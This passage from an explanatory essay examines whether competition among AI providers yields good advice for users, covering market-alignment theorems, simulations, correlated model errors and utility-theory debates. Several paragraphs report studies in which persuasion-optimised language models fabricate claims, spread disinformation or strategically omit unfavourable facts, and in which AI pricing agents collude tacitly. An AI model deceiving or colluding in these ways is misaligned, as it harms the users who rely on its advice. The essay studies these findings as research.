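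The same must happen whenever the judge's utility is the sum of the advisers' utilities. If full information would help the judge, the advisers' gains and losses from it add up to a net gain, so at least one adviser would gain by revealing the truth. But that adviser has to notice what the other one is doing.

### Talking to all the systems

The judge example belongs to a version of the model in which the user consults every system before acting. Collina and colleagues prove two results for that version and one for the selection game.

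| What the user does | Further assumption | Guarantee in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best single system | None | At most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned system |
| Consults all the systems and responds optimally | A perfectly aligned system could lead the user to exactly the best action | At most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned system |
| Consults all the systems, reports beliefs honestly and chooses with some randomness | The user's information and the systems' information overlap in a certain way | Worse than with everyone's information combined by at most 2ε, plus an estimation error and a cost of randomness |

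For the second row, the first step of the proof requires a further assumption. A user who consults every system combines what they reveal. If one provider switches to the aligned policy, the others still follow their old policies, so what the user learns can depend on which provider switched. In that case, there is no single lottery D* to compare with D. This problem does not arise if the aligned policy always leads the user to the best action, as it does if a system can reveal all its information.

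In this version, an honest equilibrium exists whatever the providers' objectives, as long as there are at least two providers and a system can reveal everything. If two systems already reveal everything, neither provider can change what the user learns by changing its own policy. Market alignment is needed to rule out bad equilibria that may also exist.

The third row drops the requirement that the user can learn exactly which action is best. In each round, the user reports a current estimate of how good each action is. At the end, the user picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(λ × estimated utility), where a higher λ makes the choice less random. Small errors in the estimates then change the user's behaviour only slightly, whereas a user who always picked the action with the highest estimate might switch because of a tiny error. The randomness lowers the user's expected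 utility by at most ln(number of actions) ÷ λ.

This result also requires the user's information to be less useful once the systems' information is known, as when both have noisy readings of the same signal. The estimation error shrinks as the conversation gets longer, but the proof's upper bounds on it shrink very slowly. With three possible actions, the proof guarantees errors below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 90% of conversations only after about 90 trillion rounds. Real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the proof doesn't show this.

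The selection game avoids all this by changing what the user does. But its guarantee is sometimes weaker, because even a perfectly aligned system may be unable to tell the user everything in a short conversation.

### Simulated competition

Collina and colleagues also simulated the selection game, using two invented tables of utilities with five AI systems each and one table based on movie ratings. In the movie table, the user's utility for a film was its average rating, and the six systems' utilities reflected the tastes of action, comedy, drama, science fiction, thriller and romance fans. The user had no information of their own, and each system's policy consisted of one recommendation for each possible situation.

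Each system started with the policy that was best for itself, and the user picked the system whose recommendations were most useful. The others then took turns offering new policies that both they and the user preferred to the current one, until none could make such an offer. The researchers repeated this for every possible group of systems from each table, and also searched for each group's worst equilibrium for the user.

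The user's utility never fell below the guaranteed level. In some groups it was exactly at that level even though ε was above zero, so no better guarantee is possible in general, but in most groups it was higher. In about a quarter of the groups from the movie table, the bidding ended in an equilibrium that was better for the user than the worst one. Adding a second system to the first brought a large gain in most cases.

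These results confirm the theorem in small games, as they had to unless the proof or the code was wrong. Cases where market alignment fails are more informative, because the theorem doesn't cover them. In their abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, Collina and colleagues report that competition does not always help the user in those cases.

### Many users with different values

Providers serve many people at once. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the selection game to several users, each of whom picks a system. A provider's utility then depends on what all the users do. The results depend on whether a provider can have a different policy for each user, as with a chatbot that remembers its users, or must offer everyone the same public model, such as one that anyone can download.

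The condition of weak market alignment has two parts. First, each provider's utility must be close to a weighted sum of separate components, one for each user's action. For example, a company may care more about some customers than others, but its interest in what one customer does can't depend on what another does. Second, each user's utility must be close to a weighted blend of the components that concern that user.

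Under this condition, tailored policies give every user a guarantee like the one in the single-user game. If a user were getting poor advice, some provider could gain by offering that user a better policy without affecting anyone else. The allowed loss is 2ε for the error in the user's blend, plus a term for the error in the providers' sums. The second term is large if a provider that matters to the user's blend gives that user little weight in its own objective. Providers may know different things, so the comparison is with an aligned system that has only the information they share.

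Public models can fail completely under the same condition. Collina and colleagues show this with a market of two providers and two users. Both providers know a fact that has 20 equally likely values. Each user can name a value or pass. The right answer is worth 1 to a user, passing 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. A blind guess is worth 0.05 on average, so without advice both users pass.

Each provider has a favourite user. The provider gets a utility of ⅓ if its favourite answers correctly, plus ⅔ if the other user passes. Weak market alignment holds exactly, because each user's utility is a weighted sum of whether they answer correctly and whether they pass, and providers care about both.

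If both public models reveal nothing, both users pass and each provider gets a utility of ⅔. A provider whose model revealed the fact would inform both users, and its utility would fall to ⅓. Revealing part of the truth doesn't help the provider either, since the two users have the same information and always react the same way. So revealing nothing is an equilibrium, and the users get 0.1 each when they could have had 1.

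With tailored policies, each provider tells its favourite user the fact and keeps it from the other. Both users learn it and get 1, but each provider gets only ⅓ because the other user hears the fact from its rival. The authors compare this to the known result that competing firms may drive all their prices down when they can charge each customer a different price. With only one provider, however, tailoring can make it easier to exploit each user separately.

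Public models work under a stricter condition, strong market alignment, which reverses the direction of the blend. Each provider's utility must be close to a weighted blend of the users' utilities, and every user must have a positive weight with at least one provider. If a provider also has a policy that is best for all users at once, such as revealing everything, then every user is guaranteed good advice. Otherwise, users can spend the first round of conversation telling a public model which kind of user they are. They have no reason to lie, because each gets the policy that suits them best. They lose only the value of that one round.

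When a new user arrives whose values fit no blend, existing users keep their guarantee with tailored policies but can lose it with public models. In one example, a provider that used to reveal everything to its only user stops doing so when a second user arrives, because it does better if the newcomer stays uninformed. The first user's utility drops from 1 to ⅔.

### How much depends on the assumptions

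The theorem describes what happens in equilibrium, but not how providers would find one, which is very hard in general. Hossain and colleagues (2024), cited by Yachbes and Tardos, showed that when several senders try to persuade one receiver, even computing one sender's best policy against the others is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves all such problems in a reasonable time. Real companies might still improve their policies by trial and error, as in the simulations, but they could also end up like the judge's two advisers, who respond to the judge but not to each other.

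Commitment is a reasonable assumption for a model with fixed weights and no memory. Collina and colleagues expect it to become less realistic as AI systems keep information between sessions and change their behaviour over time. A provider could then give good advice during the trial period and worse advice afterwards. Their model also needs the user and the providers to start from the same probabilities, because they would otherwise disagree about how good a policy is on average.

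The assumption that users draw correct conclusions from what they hear is harder to defend. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded language models only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, the average shift in belief rose from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger of two models. On one set of test cases, fabricated claims per conversation rose from about one to more than six. A user who knew the model's policy, as the theorem assumes, would have stopped believing such claims, so fabricating them would not have increased the model's reward.

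Competition can make this worse if users choose systems for the wrong reasons. *Moloch's Bargain* describes simulations in which developers optimized language models to win over audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. In the selection game, a provider can win the user only by giving advice that leads to better results, but if users choose systems by how convincing they sound, providers have to compete on that instead.

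Letting users check claims only partly protects them from being misled. *Verification Required* (2026) found in experiments that AI systems trying to persuade a receiver mostly stopped fabricating when the receiver could verify their claims, but left out unfavourable facts more often. A careful user can deal with omission more easily than fabrication, because a user who knows that a system would have mentioned good news can treat its silence as bad news. One of the models that relied heavily on omission made receivers more sceptical, which made it less persuasive.

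In an equilibrium, no provider gains by changing its policy alone, but providers might still do better by colluding. Collusion is less of a threat when there is one user and the blend is exact. Any provider can break an agreement by adopting the aligned policy, so an agreement lasts only if all of them weakly prefer it to the result of that policy. The user then weakly prefers it too, because the user's values are a blend of the providers' objectives.

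Side payments between the companies can undo this benefit. Suppose the second company agrees to leave the doctor's market to the first. The first system's expected utility rises from 7 to 8.33, and the second's falls from 7 to 3. If a unit of utility is worth $1,000 to each company, the first gains about $1,333 and the second loses $4,000, so the first can't gain by paying the second to leave. If a unit is worth $10,000 to the first company and still $1,000 to the second, the first gains about $13,333 and can easily cover the second's loss. The doctor's expected utility then falls back to 5.67, although the two systems' utilities still average to the doctor's own. Providers with several users can trade favours without money. In the market with two favourite users, both providers would be better off if they agreed to tell nobody anything.

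Experiments on pricing suggest that AI systems can collude without an explicit agreement. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of patient AI agents kept prices above the competitive level. Some differences between the agents weakened this effect, but a difference in model size could strengthen it, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) found no evidence in other simulated markets that pairing models from different providers reliably disrupts collusion. This evidence is indirect, since the agents were setting prices or output rather than giving advice, but it gives some reason to doubt that a variety of models is enough to prevent collusion.

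The AI systems in the model only give advice, and the user always takes the final action. A doctor who distrusts a recommendation can ignore it, so even a system without rivals couldn't leave the doctor worse off than a blind pick would. An AI agent that orders drugs or sends messages by itself removes that protection. The proof for the selection game could still apply if the user knew in advance what each agent would do in every situation and could choose between them on that basis. It would not cover an agent that can act against the user's wishes after being chosen, or prevent the user from switching to a rival.

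## How many AI systems it takes, and how different they must be

The guarantee for users of competing AI systems is useful only if the alignment error ε is small. How small ε can be depends on the number of systems and how their objectives differ.

### Exact blends

With m outcomes, a utility function is a point in m − 1 dimensions, while the weighted blends of k systems fill a region of at most k dimensions. If k is less than m − 1, that region has no volume, like a flat sheet in a room, and a randomly chosen utility function has zero chance of lying in it. Three treatments and ten possible patient conditions already make 30 outcomes, so with fewer than 29 systems an exact blend would be a coincidence.

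Even 29 systems would rarely be enough, because some of the weights may have to be negative. If each system is as likely to have any given preferences as the exact opposite ones, each weight is as likely to be negative as positive. The chance that no weight is negative is then 1 in 4 for two systems and three treatments, but about 1 in 537 million for 29 systems and 30 outcomes.

Adding a few more systems can change this. The patient who reacts badly to treatment c has utilities of 7, 7 and 5 for a, b and c, which no blend of the two original systems can match. Suppose a third system values the treatments at 8, 4 and 3. Half of the first system's numbers plus all of the second's and third's gives 13.5 for every treatment, so the systems' preferences cancel out in these proportions. Adding this mixture to any weighted sum changes only the constant, so it can be used to remove negative weights.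 The patient's weights were −½, −½ and, for the new system, 0. Adding the mixture once changes them to 0, ½ and 1. Half of the second system's numbers plus the third's, minus 1.5, gives the patient's utilities of 7, 7 and 5.

The same method works for every possible utility function over these three treatments. No swap between two different lotteries now suits all three systems, so the unanimity condition rules nobody out. With m outcomes, this takes at least m systems. If the systems' preferences are random in the way described above, 2(m − 1) systems have an even chance of being enough, or four systems for three treatments and 58 for 30 outcomes.

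Real objectives have more structure than random points. If everyone's rating of the 30 outcomes were a weighted sum of how well the patient recovers, how bad the side effects are and what the treatment costs, three dimensions would be enough to describe all the ratings, however many outcomes there were. An approximate blend can also exist with far fewer than m systems if their biases cancel or their errors average out.

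### Biases that cancel

A system's bias is its utility function minus the user's. When the weights add up to 1, the blend equals the user's utility function plus the weighted sum of the biases, so it is exact if that sum is a constant. Two systems are enough for any number of outcomes, as long as their biases point in opposite directions. The biases can differ in strength, because a system with twice the bias can get half the weight. Collina and colleagues describe such biases as "approximately zero-sum under some non-negative reweighting".

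Adding more systems helps when their errors don't fully cancel. Averaging the two systems that overrate only their own company's drug, each by four points, wipes out the generic's two-point lead. With ten such companies, the average overrates each sponsored drug by only 0.4 points, and the generic stays 1.6 points ahead. Shifting the average by a constant halves the largest error in both cases, so ε falls from 1 with two systems to 0.2 with ten.

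This works only if the companies favour different products. If half of them favoured the same drug, their systems' average would overrate it by two points no matter how many companies there were.

### Independent errors around the right target

Developers may also try to give a system the user's objective and fail. Collina and colleagues model this by treating training as a random process that produces each system's utility function independently. For every combination of an action and a state of the world, a system's utility matches the user's on average, but any one system may be far off. All utilities lie between 0 and 1.

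The simple average of k such systems approaches the user's utility function as k grows. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the average is off by more than ε on a given pair:

chance of a miss ≤ 2e^(−2kε²)

With N pairs, the chance of a miss on at least one of them is at most N times as large. To keep it below δ, it is enough that

k > ln(2N/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

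For 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(40,000) is about 10.6. If ε is also 0.05, dividing 10.6 by 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 gives about 2,120 systems. The user could still lose up to 2ε, or a tenth of the utility scale.

| Action-state pairs | Systems for ε = 0.1 | Systems for ε = 0.05 | Systems for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 240 | 958 | 23,938 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 2,120 | 52,984 |
| 1,000,000 | 876 | 3,501 | 87,522 |

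The number of pairs matters much less for approximate blends than for exact ones. Going from a thousand pairs to a million adds about 1,400 systems when ε is 0.05, whereas halving ε always quadruples the number of systems.

The bound is also conservative, because it allows for errors as large as the scale permits. If each system's errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 66 systems would be enough for 1,000 pairs and an ε of 0.05. That is still more than the number of companies that train leading models.

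### A bias that all the systems share

Adding systems doesn't correct an error that all of them make. Suppose every system overrates treatment a by three points and also makes random errors of its own. As the number of systems grows, the random errors cancel out and the average scores for a, b and c approach 8, 5 and 7, compared with the doctor's 5, 5 and 7. Adding systems only makes it more certain that the average will favour a.

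Unequal weights can correct a shared bias if some systems' random errors happen to outweigh it, but not if every system errs far enough in the same direction. If every system rates a at least as highly as c, so does every weighted blend. The doctor rates a two points below c, so ε is at least 1 for any number of such systems.

Errors can also be partly shared. If the errors of any two systems have a correlation of ρ, averaging k systems reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

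effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The effective number of systems stays below 1/ρ, however large k becomes. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 2,120 systems in the example above would be equivalent to about ten independent ones.

### Fitting blends to human judgments

Collina and colleagues tested how well blends fit in practice. In one test, they used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, and the "human" was a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, instructed to judge like an everyday person with common sense. They created 100 AI personas by having a larger model reword these instructions 100 times and having GPT-4.1 mini score the scenarios again under each version. In another test, they fitted a blend of 100 similar personas to people's average ratings of films from the MovieLens dataset. In both tests, they fitted the weights on four fifths of the items and measured the error on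 the rest, rotating which fifth they held back.

The best blend of 100 personas had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single persona's on ETHICS, and 71–75% lower on MovieLens. Squaring the errors exaggerates the improvement. The typical error fell by about 31% on ETHICS and by 46–50% on MovieLens.

A plain average of the personas did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single persona. If the personas' errors had been independent and centred on the right answer, averaging 100 of them would have removed nearly all the error, so the personas evidently shared biases. The fitted blends did better by relying on a minority whose errors offset one another. With no limit on the total weight, they used about 18 of the 100 personas on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. The researchers got similar results with personas that had clearly different outlooks, such as a utilitarian,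 a legal analyst and a fan of romance films.

All these personas came from one model, so the tests measure the variety that prompts can produce, not the variety among rival companies' models. A test with separate models used Pew Research Center surveys of American public opinion, with 50 respondents sampled from each of several surveys. A respondent's utility was highest for the answer they had given and zero for the others. For each of nine language models, the utility of an answer depended on how likely the model was to choose it. The best blend of models fitted the respondents more closely than the best single model did, and the error generally fell as the researchers added models. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so they may differ from each other more or less than today's do.

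In their 2026 follow-up, Collina and colleagues fitted blends to demographic groups instead of individuals, using Pew surveys from 2017 and 2021. A group's utility for an answer was the share of its members who chose it. More models again improved the fit, with diminishing returns, but the groups hardest to fit still had errors 5–20% above the average for their category. Among political groups, the hardest to fit was always "very conservative". Among religious groups, it was Protestants in one survey and agnostics in the other.

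The follow-up also tested the stricter condition for public models, under which each model's utility must be a blend of the groups' utilities, and found errors about 30–40% larger. The guarantee for a group divides the error by the largest weight any model gives that group. With only one model on the market, this multiplied the error for the worst-served political group by about 7 if that model was the best one and by more than 10,000 if it was the worst. Adding one or two models reduced the multiplier by orders of magnitude, because different models gave weight to different groups.

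These experiments measured average errors, not ε, which is the largest error over all outcomes and can be much larger than the average. Suppose a blend is off by 0.02 on 999 scenarios and by 0.6 on the last one. Its root mean squared error is about 0.03, but ε is 0.6, so a guarantee that allows a loss of 2ε, or 1.2, is worthless on a scale from 0 to 1. Collina and colleagues point out that a small average error is necessary for a small ε but not sufficient.

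Like the ratings, the survey answers did not come from choices between lotteries. If 60% of a group choose an answer, we know how many people prefer it but not how much any of them would give up to get it. A blend can match these percentages closely and still be wrong about which risks the group would accept.

### How alike leading models are

Averaging many systems helps most when they make different mistakes, but leading language models often make the same ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A judgment counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent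 ones, and no number of similar models would be equivalent to more than about 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one.

Choosing models from different developers makes their errors only slightly less correlated. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models on a mixture of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. In a larger pool of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the number expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

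Models that fail on the same question also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that on multiple-choice legal questions, the models that failed picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several hundred models and found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models. Better training may therefore make errors rarer without making them more independent.

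Most of this evidence concerns right and wrong answers, not objectives. Two drug companies could build systems that share a base model and all its mistakes about pharmacology, and still want doctors to prescribe different drugs. Correlated mistakes therefore weaken the argument that training errors will average out much more than the argument that competing companies' biases will cancel.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied values more directly in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. More capable models had more similar utility functions, which the researchers tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. This kind of convergence would narrow the wedge of possible blends on the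 graph of three treatments. It would not harm users whose values lie where the models are converging, but it would leave more of the other users outside the wedge.

Developers' models still differ when values conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 requests that each set two legitimate values against each other. One request asked for a paragraph, with no caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would halve its computing costs. Another model scored how strongly each response favoured each value, from 0 to 6. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most models diverged substantially on over 70,000.

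For most values, the models' priorities differed by company. Claude models gave priority to ethical responsibility, Gemini to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to efficiency. The researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so the counts show that the models' priorities differ, but not how often the models diverge in ordinary use. A blend also needs some models that care more about a value than the user does and others that care less, so it may not fit a user who cares less about efficiency than all of them.

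How a study measures similarity can change the result. One well-known paper argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind" because different models give much the same answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, pointed out that the paper had compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests. Any two answers to the same request share a lot, which explains much but not all of the similarity. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. This fits the persona experiments, where rewording a prompt was enough to produce useful variety from a single model.

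### Whether language models have utility functions

A blend of AI systems' utility functions requires each system to have one. Mazeika and colleagues found signs that language models increasingly do. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, violating transitivity. Larger models also valued lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, closer to their expected utility. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used the same method to fit utility functions to seven newer models' choices on questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. These functions correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, but the study also reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behavior.

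Preferences that look coherent on a fixed list can become inconsistent when the options vary slightly. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested this with 100 "ladders", each a series of statements that differ by degrees, and compared every step of a ladder with the same 30 other statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose the ladder's statement more often at each higher step, but the models often did not. Some preferred an improved outcome to the original and the original to an alternative, yet preferred the alternative to the improved outcome. Whether a model reasoned before answering affected its coherence more than its size did.

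Results were weaker still for moral choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or an act of cruelty. Each model faced 12 sets of these choices, covering six levels of severity and both orders of presentation. In 60% of the sets, a single ranking of the values matched the model's more likely choice in every pair, but the model made all of those choices with at least 90% probability in only 13% of the sets. Swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. The models answered without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent.

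When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For at least three of those models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Averaging had created both the coherence and the agreement between models. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, which may have produced some of the coherence and convergence they found.

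One explanation for the inconsistency is that a model contains several sets of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain the cycles in the models' choices, even with the prompt and the order of the options fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted new choices better. The number of rankings varied from one to about five, depending on the model and the task. If different prompts bring out different rankings, a company could build several systems with different objectives from one model.

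*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) studied models choosing between actions with uncertain results. Utilities inferred from these choices described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. Blends fitted to stated ratings, like those in the persona experiments, may therefore combine ratings that poorly reflect how the models act.

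The market guarantee allows for some incoherence. Suppose each provider acts as if it had a utility function but fails to notice gains below a certain margin. It might then keep its policy even though the aligned policy would be better for it by up to that margin. The proof adds up the providers' inequalities according to their weights, so the user's possible loss rises from 2ε to 2ε plus the weighted sum of the margins. If the weights add up to 1 and every margin is 0.05, the extra loss is at most 0.05.

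Most of the tests above can't show how large these margins are, because they count how often a utility function mispredicts a choice, not how much utility is at stake. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, measured the size of the inconsistencies. They asked six models for numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a particular person would pay for one. Even the best-fitting utility function left large inconsistencies in all three domains. The judgments were about other people's preferences, not the models' own objectives, but an AI system that serves a user has to make such judgments.

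## What the weights mean when utility scales cannot be compared

The doctor's utilities for treatments a, b and c are half of the first system's numbers plus half of the second system's. Suppose we multiply all of the first system's numbers by ten, from 9, 1 and 7 to 90, 10 and 70. The new numbers describe the same preferences, but the weight that recovers the doctor's utilities falls from ½ to 1/20:

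1/20 × (90, 10, 70) + ½ × (1, 9, 7) = (5, 5, 7)

Someone who saw only the weights might conclude that the doctor agrees with the second system ten times as much as with the first, although nobody's preferences have changed. A weight converts a system's units into the doctor's, so it doesn't measure agreement until something fixes the units. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that an arbitrary unit lets us build the weights into the scales, so we can even make every weight equal to 1. For example, if we halve both systems' original numbers, the doctor's utilities are the sum of the halved numbers.

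The sign of a weight doesn't depend on the units, and neither do the doctor's trade-offs. Prescribing a instead of b takes the first system from its worst treatment to its best, and does the reverse for the second. The doctor is indifferent between a and b, so moving the first system across its whole range matters exactly as much to the doctor as moving the second across its own. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* studies a more general comparison of this kind, in which a planner trades the chance of one agent's best outcome against the chance of another's, and each change is matched by an equal and opposite change in the chance of that agent's worst outcome. Probabilities have no arbitrary unit, so the rates at which the planner trades them don't depend on the utility scales.

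### Which results survive a change of units

Whether a weighted blend exists doesn't depend on the units either. Multiplying the first system's utilities by ten moves its point on the graph of the three treatments from (2, −6) to (20, −60), which is on the same ray from the origin. So the wedge of weighted blends doesn't change, and the doctor's point is still inside it.

The segment of convex combinations does move, and now runs from (20, −60) to (−6, 2). It does not contain the doctor's point, because the weights that reproduce that point, 1/20 and ½, add up to only 0.55. With weights that add up to 1, the best blend is about 0.82 points off on each treatment. A constant that ignores both systems would be only slightly worse, at one point off.

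Collina and colleagues keep all utilities between 0 and 1 and note that their guarantees hold whatever the weights add up to. The sum matters only in their result for a user who chooses with some randomness, where the additional error terms grow in proportion to the sum.

This flexibility is useful even when every utility function runs from 0 to 1. The doctor's utilities are then 0, 0 and 1, the first system's are 1, 0 and ¾, and the second's are 0, 1 and ¾. An exact fit needs weights of 2 and 2, with a constant of −2. If the weights must add up to 1, the smallest ε is 0.375, and a loss of up to 0.75 could leave the doctor worse off than picking at random would. The doctor could instead choose a unit four times as large, which gives utilities of 0, 0 and ¼ and allows weights of ½ and ½. The two solutions are equally bad for a user who chooses with some randomness, because weights of 2 and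 2 make the error terms four times as large, while the larger unit leaves the error terms unchanged but shrinks the doctor's scale to a quarter of its length.

### Whether the sum measures well-being

In Harsanyi's original setting, the meaning of the units was a moral question. Utilitarians hold that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. Harsanyi presented the theorem as an argument for this view, but the argument works only if the utilities in the sum measure well-being. Amartya Sen objected that they may not, because expected-utility numbers represent only preferences between lotteries.

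Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. They find 25 units of well-being for certain as good as a coin toss between 0 and 100, since both have an expected utility of 5. Their utility function correctly describes this caution, but it isn't proportional to their well-being.

The difference matters when we add up several people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare two outcomes. In the first, two people have five units of well-being each, and in the second, one has ten and the other has none. Total well-being is the same, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But if everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, total utility is about 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one. Harsanyi's observer therefore prefers the equal outcome, which fits prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more if it goes to someone worse off. Even on Sen's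 reading, the theorem is still informative, because it connects the right attitude toward inequality with the right attitude toward risk.

John Weymark later formalized Sen's objection. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, explains that it rests on a difference between two kinds of utility. On this view, expected-utility theory is ordinal, meaning that only the ranking it represents matters, while a utilitarian sum needs cardinal utility, in which the sizes of the gaps between utilities also matter.

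The weights raise a separate problem. Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that even if each person's utility matched their well-being perfectly, the theorem would establish only a weighted sum, in which some people could count for more than others. Mongin (2019) draws the same distinction in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* and remarks that critics usually worry more about whether utility measures well-being.

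Harsanyi thought it pointless to use these numbers to evaluate policies and then refuse to call them measures of welfare, a refusal he called a "camouflage operation". Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also argues that people compare one another's utilities all the time, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. These comparisons can be wrong and still be meaningful. Utilitarians only need to compare gains and losses. Adding 100 to one friend's utility in every outcome would not change them.

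The philosopher John Broome doubts that we have a clear idea of how much better one thing is than another, even when we know which is better. Lotteries can make this idea clear, because they already give meaning to the differences between utilities. If we define differences in well-being as these differences in utility, then utility measures well-being. This approach relies on what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that a lottery is better for someone exactly when it gives them more expected well-being. Broome concedes that the hypothesis looks implausible at first, since it implies that a coin toss between doubling one's well-being and losing all of it is as good as keeping what one has.

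Greaves argues that the word "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. She compares this to asking whether a cube-shaped package that is "twice as big" needs a door twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" refers to side length, but not if it refers to volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. In the same way, Harsanyi could choose one permissible meaning of "well-being" and prove a theorem about it. But Greaves accepts the objection about weights and claims only that Harsanyi supported weighted utilitarianism.

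Weymark was less convinced by the replies available in 2005. He agreed that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected-utility theory that he and Sen had missed, but he found in it no compelling moral reason to treat utility as cardinal. Greaves gives a stronger reply by asking what other scale the critics have in mind. Sen's answer was introspection, so the dispute depends partly on whether we can learn by introspection how much better off someone is, and not only that they are better off.

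### When the utilities belong to AI systems

The question about well-being does not arise when the utilities belong to AI systems and the doctor only wants good advice. The proof that competition protects the doctor depends on which policies the providers would prefer, and expected-utility numbers represent those preferences. A different scale would be a mistake here. For example, replacing the first system's 9, 1 and 7 with their square roots gives 3, 1 and about 2.65. The treatments keep the same ranking, but c is now 82% of the way from b to a instead of 75%, so the new numbers give wrong predictions about some lotteries.

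Utilities estimated from ratings can mislead in the same way. If both systems rated c at 3 but chose between lotteries as if it were worth 7, a blend would seem to fit the patient who rates the treatments at 5, 5 and 4, even though none does.

The objection about weights also loses its moral force. If two people's well-being is measured on the same scale, impartiality gives us a reason to weight them equally, because it shouldn't matter which of them has which life. The doctor has no duty to treat the AI systems impartially. No one has to choose the weights either, since they describe the doctor's preferences.

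Philosophers disagree about whether Harsanyi's theorem involves comparisons between people. Broome argued that it assumes them, and Richard Jeffrey that it produces them. Jacob Nebel argued that it does neither, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree, because the weights convert everyone's utility into the observer's units before the addition. The doctor's case supports this view. Switching from b to a is a gain of eight points for the first system and a loss of eight for the second. With weights of ½, these become a gain and a loss of four of the doctor's points, so we can add them without knowing whether the two systems' own points are equally large.

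Anyone who has to choose weights for different people's utilities still needs a common scale. Aouad and colleagues are in this position because they want to align a single model with many users. Peter Hammond, the economist in Mongin's interview, considers comparisons of utility between people partly ethical. He gives the example of a few euros that a rich person could spend on better wine, or a poor mother on medicine that could save her child's life. Saying that the money is worth more to the mother is partly a value judgment.

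### Giving every system the same range

Someone who builds a tool for combining AI systems' objectives may have to choose weights before knowing what each user wants. Equal weights, which seem neutral, have no meaning without a normalization, a rule for fixing the zero and unit of each utility function. One common rule assigns 0 to each function's worst outcome and 1 to its best. Ranking outcomes by the sum of the resulting numbers is called relative utilitarianism.

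Two theoretical results support this rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of plausible conditions. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) weakens Arrow's conditions, applies them to preferences over lotteries, and shows that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets them. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* derives the same rule from three conditions on how a planner trades off different agents' chances of their best outcomes.

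The rule doesn't specify which outcomes to include when looking for the best and the worst. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) traces this choice to two of Arrow's requirements: preferences about unavailable options must not affect the ranking of available ones, and removing an option must not change the ranking of those that remain. No rule can meet both requirements along with the paper's other conditions. Relaxing the first leads to scales based on everything that could be available, while relaxing the second leads to scales based only on the available options.

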